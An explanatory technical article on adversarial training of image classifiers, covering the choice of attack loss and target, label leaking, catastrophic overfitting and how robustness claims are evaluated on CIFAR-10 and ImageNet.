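# The choice of loss and target for the attacks used in adversarial training

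## What does the attack inside adversarial training maximize?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make it fail. During training, an attack program alters each input so that the current version of the model does badly on it, and the model then learns from the altered input. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and later applied it to language models. Every version requires choosing a numerical measure of how badly the model does, which the attack then tries to increase. This choice is easy to overlook, and there are several options. Some have produced models that withstand strong testing, while others have mostly produced models that defeat the usual test attacks but may still fail against stronger ones.

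### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines them relative to an image x that a classifier labels correctly. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gives z a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value in range. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network that recognised a panda called it a gibbon after a change to each pixel about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

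Most of the evidence on image classifiers comes from a single setting, the CIFAR-10 dataset with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attack may change every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one problem:

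$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is the image, y is its true label, and δ is a change to the pixels from the set S of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximization holds the model's weights θ fixed and searches for the δ that makes the loss L as high as possible. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the training data.

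This formulation is attractive because a small worst-case loss on an image guarantees that no change within the budget can fool the model on that image. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) points out that finding it is NP-hard. No known efficient method is sure to succeed, so in practice every training attack is an approximate search.

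### How the search works

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy supplied the simplest search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each of the 3,072 pixel values, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. (The attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.) FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget ε in that direction. It discards the sizes because the budget limits each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the image, moving every value as far as allowed would be the best possible attack, however little each one contributed. For a linear model with n inputs and average weight magnitude m, these contributions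 add up to a shift of εmn in the output, so a tiny ε can change the output a lot when the image has thousands of values.

The loss of a real network is not a straight line, and projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for that by taking several short steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original image, so the budget allows values from 92 to 108. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, say 105. If the loss rises with this value, a step of 2 takes it to 107. Another step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. PGD computes a new gradient for each step, whereas FGSM uses one gradient for the whole distance.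 (The "descent" in PGD's name refers to the negative of the loss, so the attack increases the loss itself.) For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2.

They also checked how much the random start matters by running PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does. Every run tried to maximize cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PGD maximizes cross-entropy well, but it doesn't show whether cross-entropy is the right loss to maximize.

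### Why the attack needs a stand-in

A defender wants to know whether the model misclassifies an altered image. The 0-1 classification error measures this, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) starts from a version of the min-max problem that uses this error as L, and explains why gradient methods cannot solve it. A slight change to the pixels nearly always leaves the answer unchanged, so the error stays flat and its gradient is zero. At the border between two classes, the error is discontinuous and has no gradient. Since PGD would get no direction from this error, an attack has to maximize a substitute that varies smoothly with the pixels and tends to be high where the answer is wrong.

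The usual stand-ins start from the logits, the scores a classifier gives the classes before it turns them into probabilities. The conversion raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Take a classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat, before and after an attack:

| | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1.5, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.331, 0.547, 0.122 |
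| 0-1 error | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.408 | 1.104 |
| Margin loss | −1 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence from the original prediction | 0 | 0.245 |

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. For the original image, that is −ln 0.665, or 0.408. The loss depends on every logit, because converting logits to probabilities divides by a total to which they all contribute.

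The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Here it rises from 1 − 2 = −1 before the attack to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 after it. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. The truck logit does not affect the loss here because it is not the highest wrong-class logit.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, we multiply each class's new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then add the results. In the example, the three terms are −0.231, 0.439 and 0.037, which add up to 0.245. Swapping the two predictions changes the result slightly, to 0.239. The sum doesn't use the true label, so a perturbation that made the model far more confident of "cat" would also raise the KL divergence, even though it would do no harm.

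Cross-entropy became the default because classifiers minimize it in ordinary training, where it is a sound substitute for the 0-1 error. When a classifier is wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is at least 1. Cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the 0-1 error, and minimizing it also holds down the error. An attack maximizes cross-entropy instead, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error rises. This is the basis of Robey and colleagues' case against cross-entropy as an inner objective.

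### The inner objective and the outer loss

Adversarial training thus uses a loss twice. The attack changes the pixels to increase the inner objective, and training then changes the weights to reduce the outer loss. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, L is used for both. Danskin's theorem gives a mathematical reason for this choice. If δ really maximizes L, the ordinary weight update on x + δ lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their losses have kinks and PGD finds the maxima only approximately. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

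Nothing in the procedure forces the two to match, however. When the weights change, the perturbation is simply a constant, and training does not depend on how the attack arrived at it. The best-known method with a different loss is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its outer loss, as Gowal and colleagues write it, is

$$l_{\text{xent}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

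where f(x) is the model's prediction. The opening term is cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The other is the KL divergence between the predictions for the altered and the unaltered image, and the number β sets its weight. The attack in TRADES maximizes only the KL divergence, so it never uses the label, while the weight update does.

Gowal and colleagues then separated the attack's loss from the training loss. They trained one hybrid whose attack maximizes cross-entropy while its weights minimize the TRADES loss, and another whose attack maximizes KL divergence while its weights minimize plain cross-entropy. Both are workable training procedures. Robey and colleagues go further and argue that the objectives should differ: the attack should maximize the margin, and the weights should minimize an upper bound on the error, such as cross-entropy. By 2024 the separation was standard. The general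 algorithm in *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, has separate settings for the attack's loss and the training loss, and for the label the attack uses and the label the model learns from.

The inner objective can also include a target. The attacks above are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and moves the image towards it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives the one-step formulas for both. The targeted formula replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus, because the attack now lowers the loss for t. With the cat photograph, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model answers "dog" or "truck", whereas an attack aimed at "truck" has to raise that logit from last place above both others.

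The inner objective can also omit the true label, as in TRADES, or replace probabilities with a measure of how far the perturbation shifts the network's internal representation of the image. Whether the attack uses the label matters because a perturbation computed from the label can carry information about it. The attack can also be learned rather than fixed, with a second model trained to produce perturbations or, when the target is a language model, to write hostile prompts. This second model maximizes whatever its training rewarded, which may differ from what its designers intended.

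### Judging the result

The standard score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This score depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD it was trained against, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A 30-step attack that used a margin-type objective instead of cross-entropy gave 46.8%, so the choice of test loss hardly mattered on this model. These figures are upper limits on the model's real robustness, because another attack might succeed on images where these attacks failed.

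A defence therefore has to be tested against attacks other than the one used in training. In the same paper, networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to fit those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

A gradient attack sometimes fails because of gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. For example, multiplying all the logits in the table by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of "cat" for the original image rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD doesn't move. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.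 PGD adversarial training was not among the seven. The paper also lists warning signs of gradient masking. In most of them a weaker attack beats a stronger one, such as when a single step does more damage than many, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Another sign is that an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) made such checks routine. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a targeted margin loss, rescaled so that multiplying the logits by a constant does not change it. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model predict a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking cannot stop it in the same way. Across more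 than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was over 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the main public leaderboard, RobustBench.

In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a model that scored 93.68% on unaltered images. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack, and the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The list's 98 robust models average 53.44%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the runner-up, which scored 75.28% against it. That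 would have been the record, but evaluators lowered the figure to 73.10% by applying a workaround that Athalye and colleagues had devised for components with unusable gradients.

The record holder comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90% with further scaling. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the images no longer matched their labels.

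## What is label leaking, and when does it occur?

Label leaking occurs when a model in adversarial training learns to recover the true label from the perturbation instead of from the image. This can happen when the attack maximizes cross-entropy on the true label, because the perturbation then depends on that label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) discovered and named the effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

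### The discovery on ImageNet

Until then, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using the Inception v3 network. In each training batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions. They drew the budget at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because a model trained at one fixed budget resisted only attacks at that budget.

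One model trained on FGSM examples. Another trained on examples from "step l.l.", a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the model considers least likely and never uses the true label. Each model was then up against its own training attack on the 50,000 validation images:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. (no true label) | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
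| FGSM (true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

The FGSM model did 10 to 12 points better on attacked images than on clean ones, so the attack was helping it.

Kurakin and colleagues say a label has leaked for an image if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They also found leaking in an older adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where it affected up to 79 of the 10,000 test images, depending on the attack budget. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than leaking removed, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy.

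### How the label gets into the perturbation

For cross-entropy, the gradient that FGSM uses is

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

where z_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability. The true label y enters through the last term, so each label gives its own perturbation of the same image. FGSM keeps only the signs, so the perturbation has full strength even when the gradient is tiny. Training then rewards the model for answering y on the result. The model's own weights determine the gradients, so training can shape both the pattern that each label produces and the response to that pattern.

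A toy example shows what this requires. An image is so ambiguous that the model's "cat" and "dog" logits are equal. FGSM can change one pixel value by u, which is at most 8 in either direction, and the cat logit minus the dog logit is then u − u³/32. At u = 0 this difference rises with u. If the true label is "cat", FGSM therefore moves u to −8 to lower the difference, but the difference there is −8 + 16 = 8, and the model answers "cat". If the true label is "dog", FGSM moves u to 8, where the difference is −8, and the model answers "dog". The model is right both times, although the original image gave it no information about the label.

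PGD with steps of 2 gets a different result. With the label "cat", it moves from 0 to −2 and then to −4. The slope is reversed there, so it then alternates between −2 and −4. The difference is −1.75 at one point and −2 at the other, so the model answers "dog" at both. The harmful values lie between the starting point and the edge of the budget, and a single full-size step skips them.

### Remedies that leave out the label

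Kurakin and colleagues advised against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label. Their main substitute keeps the FGSM formula but puts the model's own most likely class in place of y:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, \hat y)\big), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k p_k(x)$$

Two further attacks are targeted, and lower the loss for a wrong class t:

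$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

In "step l.l.", t is the class with the lowest predicted probability, and in "step rnd." it is a random class. (Later methods target the wrong class that the model most easily confuses with the right one.) With any of these choices, the perturbation can contain only information the model already computed from the clean image, except in the rare case where the random class is the true one.

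The substitutes differed greatly in how well they worked for training. Under FGSM at budgets from 2 to 16, a model without adversarial training had an accuracy of 37% to 41%, and training with the predicted label raised this only to 40% to 43%. Training with step l.l. or step rnd. gave 72% to 77%, with clean accuracy above 76%. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended these two for training and used step l.l. for their final model.

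That model scored 77.6% on clean images and between 73.5% and 74.5% on step l.l. examples, where an ordinary model scored about 30%. Against the same attack in many small steps, the robustness was almost gone:

| Iterative attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the least likely class | Step l.l. | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
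| Away from the true class | Step l.l. | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Away from the true class | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Adversarial training left the model slightly less accurate against the iterative attack that moves away from the true class. Removing the true label from the attack had brought accuracy under attack back below clean accuracy, as expected, but the model was still robust only to single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues reported these results and also tried training on iterative examples, without success. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues achieved robustness to iterative attacks with PGD training on the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

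### Leaking without labels

The symptom of label leaking can also appear in a model that never trained on label-dependent perturbations, even though such a model should have no reason to learn to decode them. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only step l.l. examples. The network scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM examples with a budget of 16, but 9.2% under iterative FGSM with a budget of 4. There is a hint of this in the ImageNet results too, where the step l.l. model's accuracy under FGSM rose from 72.9% to 76.2% as the budget grew from 2 to 8.

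To explain label leaking, Na and colleagues measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version, averaged over 128 test images, on 20-layer networks. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, so it works well only if that gradient still points towards higher loss further out. After adversarial training, the correlation fell quickly as the budget grew, and it was slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3, where going further in the FGSM direction lowers the loss. They also found that the gradients at the step l.l. and FGSM versions of an image stay similar, which would explain how training on one attack distorts the loss along the other. On this account, leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training, whether or not the attack uses the label.

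The negative correlation was small and varied a lot between images, and Na and colleagues offer it only as a possible reason. But it fits the toy example, in which the loss for "cat" rises and then falls as u goes from 0 to −8. Their result also shows that we can't conclude from high FGSM accuracy alone that a model decodes labels, because the loss may instead rise and then fall in the direction FGSM takes.

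Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why training would produce such a bend. One-step training minimizes the loss on the examples that the one-step attack finds, and an expressive enough model can make that loss small in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. Or it can become a model on which the attack works badly:

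$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

They call this second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what the designer wanted. The training loss is low for both solutions, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

They found the degenerate solution in the ImageNet model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with step l.l., an attack that was expected to avoid label leaking. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained model. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradients grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so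 they had not vanished, but they had become less useful to an attacker.

Transferring examples between models gave further evidence that adversarial training had weakened the attack, and not just made the model more resistant to it. Step l.l. examples computed on the adversarially trained model made it fail on 26.6% of images, whereas those computed on an undefended Inception v4 made it fail on 36.3%. An attacker without access to the model did better than one with full access, which is a sign of gradient masking. The adversarially trained model's examples were also relatively weak against other networks, fooling Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3.

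Tramèr and colleagues therefore proposed adding training examples perturbed using other, fixed models. The model being trained cannot affect the strength of those examples, whatever label the attack uses.

### Catastrophic overfitting

On CIFAR-10, this failure often arrives suddenly. Partway through one-step training, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or jumps. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Robey and colleagues recorded it in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. Their table has one column for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and one for the end of training:

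| Test | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.96% | 75.43% |
| FGSM | 94.26% | 94.22% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 42.64% | 1.49% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 41.56% | 0.00% |

FGSM accuracy was far above clean accuracy at both checkpoints, but the best checkpoint was still fairly robust to PGD. In this run, the symptom of label leaking appeared without a collapse. This symptom is a good reason to distrust an FGSM score, but it doesn't show how robust the model is to other attacks.

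In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether collapsed models decode labels. They gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checked whether the network predicted it. Chance is 10%, and a healthy network should score lower because the attack pushes it away from the label. A collapsed network trained with a budget of 16/255 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time. With a budget of 8/255, the figure peaked at about 40%. They also gradually increased the perturbation on one example image. A small perturbation fooled the network, while one near the full budget made it predict whichever label the attack had used, as in the toy example.

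He and colleagues also located where this happens in the network. In a collapsed network trained at 8/255, they removed the first-layer channel, out of 64, whose output varied most across images. FGSM accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. When they then continued training, the network regained robustness to PGD for a while. They chose settings to make the collapse reliable, with no random start for the attack and no weight decay, so decoding may be weaker in other training runs.

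### Recent work on the cause

Research in 2025 and 2026 partly supports the label account. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that, after a collapse, adding label information from certain images to other images makes the network much more likely to predict the intended class. The proposed remedy removes this information during training.

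Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. They kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalized each perturbation for resembling its class average. With a budget of 16/255, one-step training from a random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under 10-step PGD without the penalty and 33.99% with it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although a penalty can stabilize training for more than one reason. They also found that after a collapse the perturbations for different classes largely overlap, and that in one of the two methods they studied, class-specific patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations. The collapsed model scored 76.62% under FGSM and 80.80%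 on clean images, so a model can collapse without its FGSM accuracy rising above its clean accuracy.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, explains catastrophic overfitting without referring to labels. Pan saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Over one interval, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by about 70% or more. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it does little to reverse the collapse.

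Pan describes the training attack after the collapse as a "no-op", meaning that the model is in effect training on clean images. This explanation is incomplete, because an attack that did nothing would leave FGSM accuracy equal to clean accuracy, and He and colleagues measured 99.3% FGSM accuracy and 75.9% clean accuracy. The two accounts may describe successive stages, in which the attack first stops working and the network then learns to use the label that the perturbation still contains. Pan studied the collapse, while He and colleagues found that the ability to recover random labels kept growing over later epochs. Nobody in these papers tested that sequence directly.

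Other explanations concern what the model learns or which pixels the attack changes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed model has forgotten almost all the features that several classes share. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, study attacks that may change only a few pixels, and attribute the collapse to one-step attacks choosing those pixels poorly. Researchers still don't agree on the cause, but most of these explanations involve a one-step attack that no longer finds harmful perturbations.

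### Does leaking matter for multi-step training?

Kurakin and colleagues reported that label leaking disappears with an iterative attack, presumably because the attack's output is more varied and harder to predict. Later results are consistent with this. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model was far less accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, so it gained no visible advantage from the label information in the perturbation. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the loss on FGSM and PGD examples during training. The gap became large in one-step training once gradient masking set in, but in PGD training it was small at the beginning and at the end.

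The exception is PGD with very large steps. When He and colleagues trained networks with a budget of 16/255, adding iterations did not prevent the collapse if the steps were 12/255 or more. Those steps are at least three quarters of the budget, while the usual steps for CIFAR-10 are a quarter. In the toy example, PGD with steps of 8 would alternate between 0 and −8 and never reach the harmful values in between.

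Label leaking is therefore a weak reason to change the objective of ordinary multi-step training. It is a better reason in one-step training, but even there, removing the label is not enough, as the step l.l. models showed, and it is not always necessary. Pan's method computes a one-step attack from cross-entropy and the true label, penalizes differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, and resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. None of its runs collapsed, and it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. These results weaken one argument for feature scattering, a 2019 method with a label-free attack, whose designers cited label leaking as a motive.

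## Should a training attack aim at a chosen wrong class?

Kurakin and colleagues aimed their training attacks at a wrong class to keep information about the true label out of the perturbation. But the choice of target also determines how hard the training examples are, and a badly chosen target can make an attacked image easier to classify than the original.

An attack can target the least likely class, a random class, or the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. The most-confusing rule uses the true label only to exclude it. For the unaltered cat photograph, the least likely class is "truck" and the most confusing is "dog".

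### Strength and variety

Suppose that an input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both starting at 0, and that the attack may change each by up to 1. The true class has a constant logit of 2. A near class has the logit 1.5 + 0.4(x₁ − x₂), and a far class has −2 + (x₂ − x₁). The two wrong classes pull in opposite directions, so the attack has to choose between them:

| | Start (0, 0) | Aimed at near class (1, −1) | Aimed at far class (−1, 1) |
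|---|---|---|---|
| True logit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Near logit | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Far logit | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy on the true class | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Aiming at the near class makes the model misclassify the example. Aiming at the far class raises that class's logit from −2 to 0 and lowers the near class's logit to 0.7. The attack fails because both are still below the true class's logit of 2. The loss on the true class also drops below its starting value, so training on this example teaches the model very little. Aiming at the near class works with any budget above 0.625, while aiming at the far class needs a budget above 2.

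An untargeted attack makes the better choice here without any rule. We can rewrite the cross-entropy gradient as

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y)$$

so each wrong class pulls on the input in proportion to its probability. In the example, the near class has a probability of 0.373 and the far class 0.011, and FGSM moves to (1, −1). An attack on the most confusing class should therefore often resemble an untargeted one.

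Random targets give more varied examples. Targeting the most confusing class may repeatedly push images of cats towards "dog", whereas random targets also push them towards "truck" and "ship". But most attacks with random targets are weak, because a random draw picks the most confusing class only one time in nine on CIFAR-10 and one time in 999 on ImageNet. The least-likely rule usually gives the weakest attack, because it always picks the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

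### Bilateral Adversarial Training

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, built a fast training method around the most-confusing rule. The method is "bilateral" because it perturbs both the image and its label. Two experiments on CIFAR-10 led them to it. In the first, training with two PGD steps of size 8 gave nearly the same robustness as seven steps of size 2 (46.2% and 47.2% under 100-step PGD), which suggested that a strong training attack might not be essential. In the second, the squared size of the loss gradient averaged 395 for an ordinary model and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. They hypothesized that small gradients make a model robust. Aiming for small gradients is risky, because they can also be a form of gradient masking.

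To perturb an image, the method starts from a random point within the budget and takes one full-size step towards the most confusing class. Wang and Zhang tested the random start and the target separately by training six models with one-step attacks:

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Least likely | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Most confusing | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
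| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

Without a random start, only the most-confusing target prevented the collapse and label leaking seen in the other two models. With a random start, the most-confusing target did only 0.4 points better than FGSM against PGD, and the least-likely target was about 12 points behind both.

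They then ran the three one-step attacks against each of the models trained with a random start, to compare the strength of the attacks themselves. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Model trained on | Under FGSM | Under most confusing | Under least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.8% | 55.4% | 75.5% |
| Least likely | 46.6% | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| Most confusing | 62.6% | 63.9% | 80.1% |

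On every model, accuracy under FGSM is within three points of accuracy under the most-confusing attack, as the gradient formula suggests. Accuracy under the least-likely attack is 16 to 27 points higher, even on the model trained against it. Wang and Zhang attribute this to how hard it is to make an image look like a very different class with a small change.

The other half of the method changes the label that the model learns from. Instead of giving the true class a weight of 1, it takes away an amount ε_y and shares it among the wrong classes:

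$$y'_k=\epsilon_y\,\frac{v_k-v_t+\gamma}{\sum_{j\neq y}(v_j-v_t+\gamma)},\qquad v_k=-\ln p_k$$

In this formula, t is the most confusing class and γ is a small constant, such as 0.01. Unlikely classes have a large v and get most of the weight, because putting weight on them raises the loss most. The setting β keeps the true class's weight at least β times that of any wrong class. With β = 9, the label for the cat photograph becomes 0.899 for "cat", 0.001 for "dog" and 0.100 for "truck". If all wrong classes were equally likely, the formula would reduce to label smoothing, a standard technique that spreads a little weight evenly over the wrong classes.

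Most of the reported gain came from the perturbed labels. Under 20-step PGD, the model trained with a most-confusing target and a random start scored 43.4%, and adding perturbed labels raised this to 55.3%. Adding the same labels to ordinary seven-step PGD training raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 53.2%. The labels are part of the outer loss, so these gains are poor evidence for choosing a target in the attack. With label smoothing, the most-confusing model scored 53.3% and the FGSM model 49.0%, so the target may still help when combined with softer labels.

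The main result came from a model trained for longer with a budget of 4/255 and tested at 8/255. It scored 63.7% under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, against 47.2% for Wang and Zhang's copy of Mądry and colleagues' model. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the figures were 59.1% and 42.1%.

In the new method's original tests on CIFAR-10, switching the 100-step attack from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered the new model's accuracy from 63.7% to 60.7%, but slightly raised the PGD-trained model's accuracy. The cross-entropy attack had therefore missed some adversarial examples on the new model. Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack and measured a far lower robust accuracy for the method.

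### Adversarial Logit Pairing on ImageNet

Targeted attacks were especially appealing on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of dog for a very similar one, which is a minor error. Athalye and colleagues had therefore recommended measuring accuracy on this dataset under targeted attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) followed this advice in their tests for *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and also used targeted attacks for all their training.

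Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training when the logits for an image and its attacked version differ:

$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x'_i)\big\|^2$$

In this formula, J is the usual loss on a batch of clean and attacked images, f gives the logits, m is the number of image pairs and λ is the weight of the penalty. The label gives only the class of an attacked image, and the penalty is meant to also tie it to the particular image it came from. With a budget of 16/255 and attacks of up to 10 steps, Kannan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty.

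Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Random-target attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The loss around some images was bumpy, so the attack needed more steps than on an ordinary model. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that unreleased models had produced the published figures, so strictly speaking the re-evaluation shows only that the released model is not robust.

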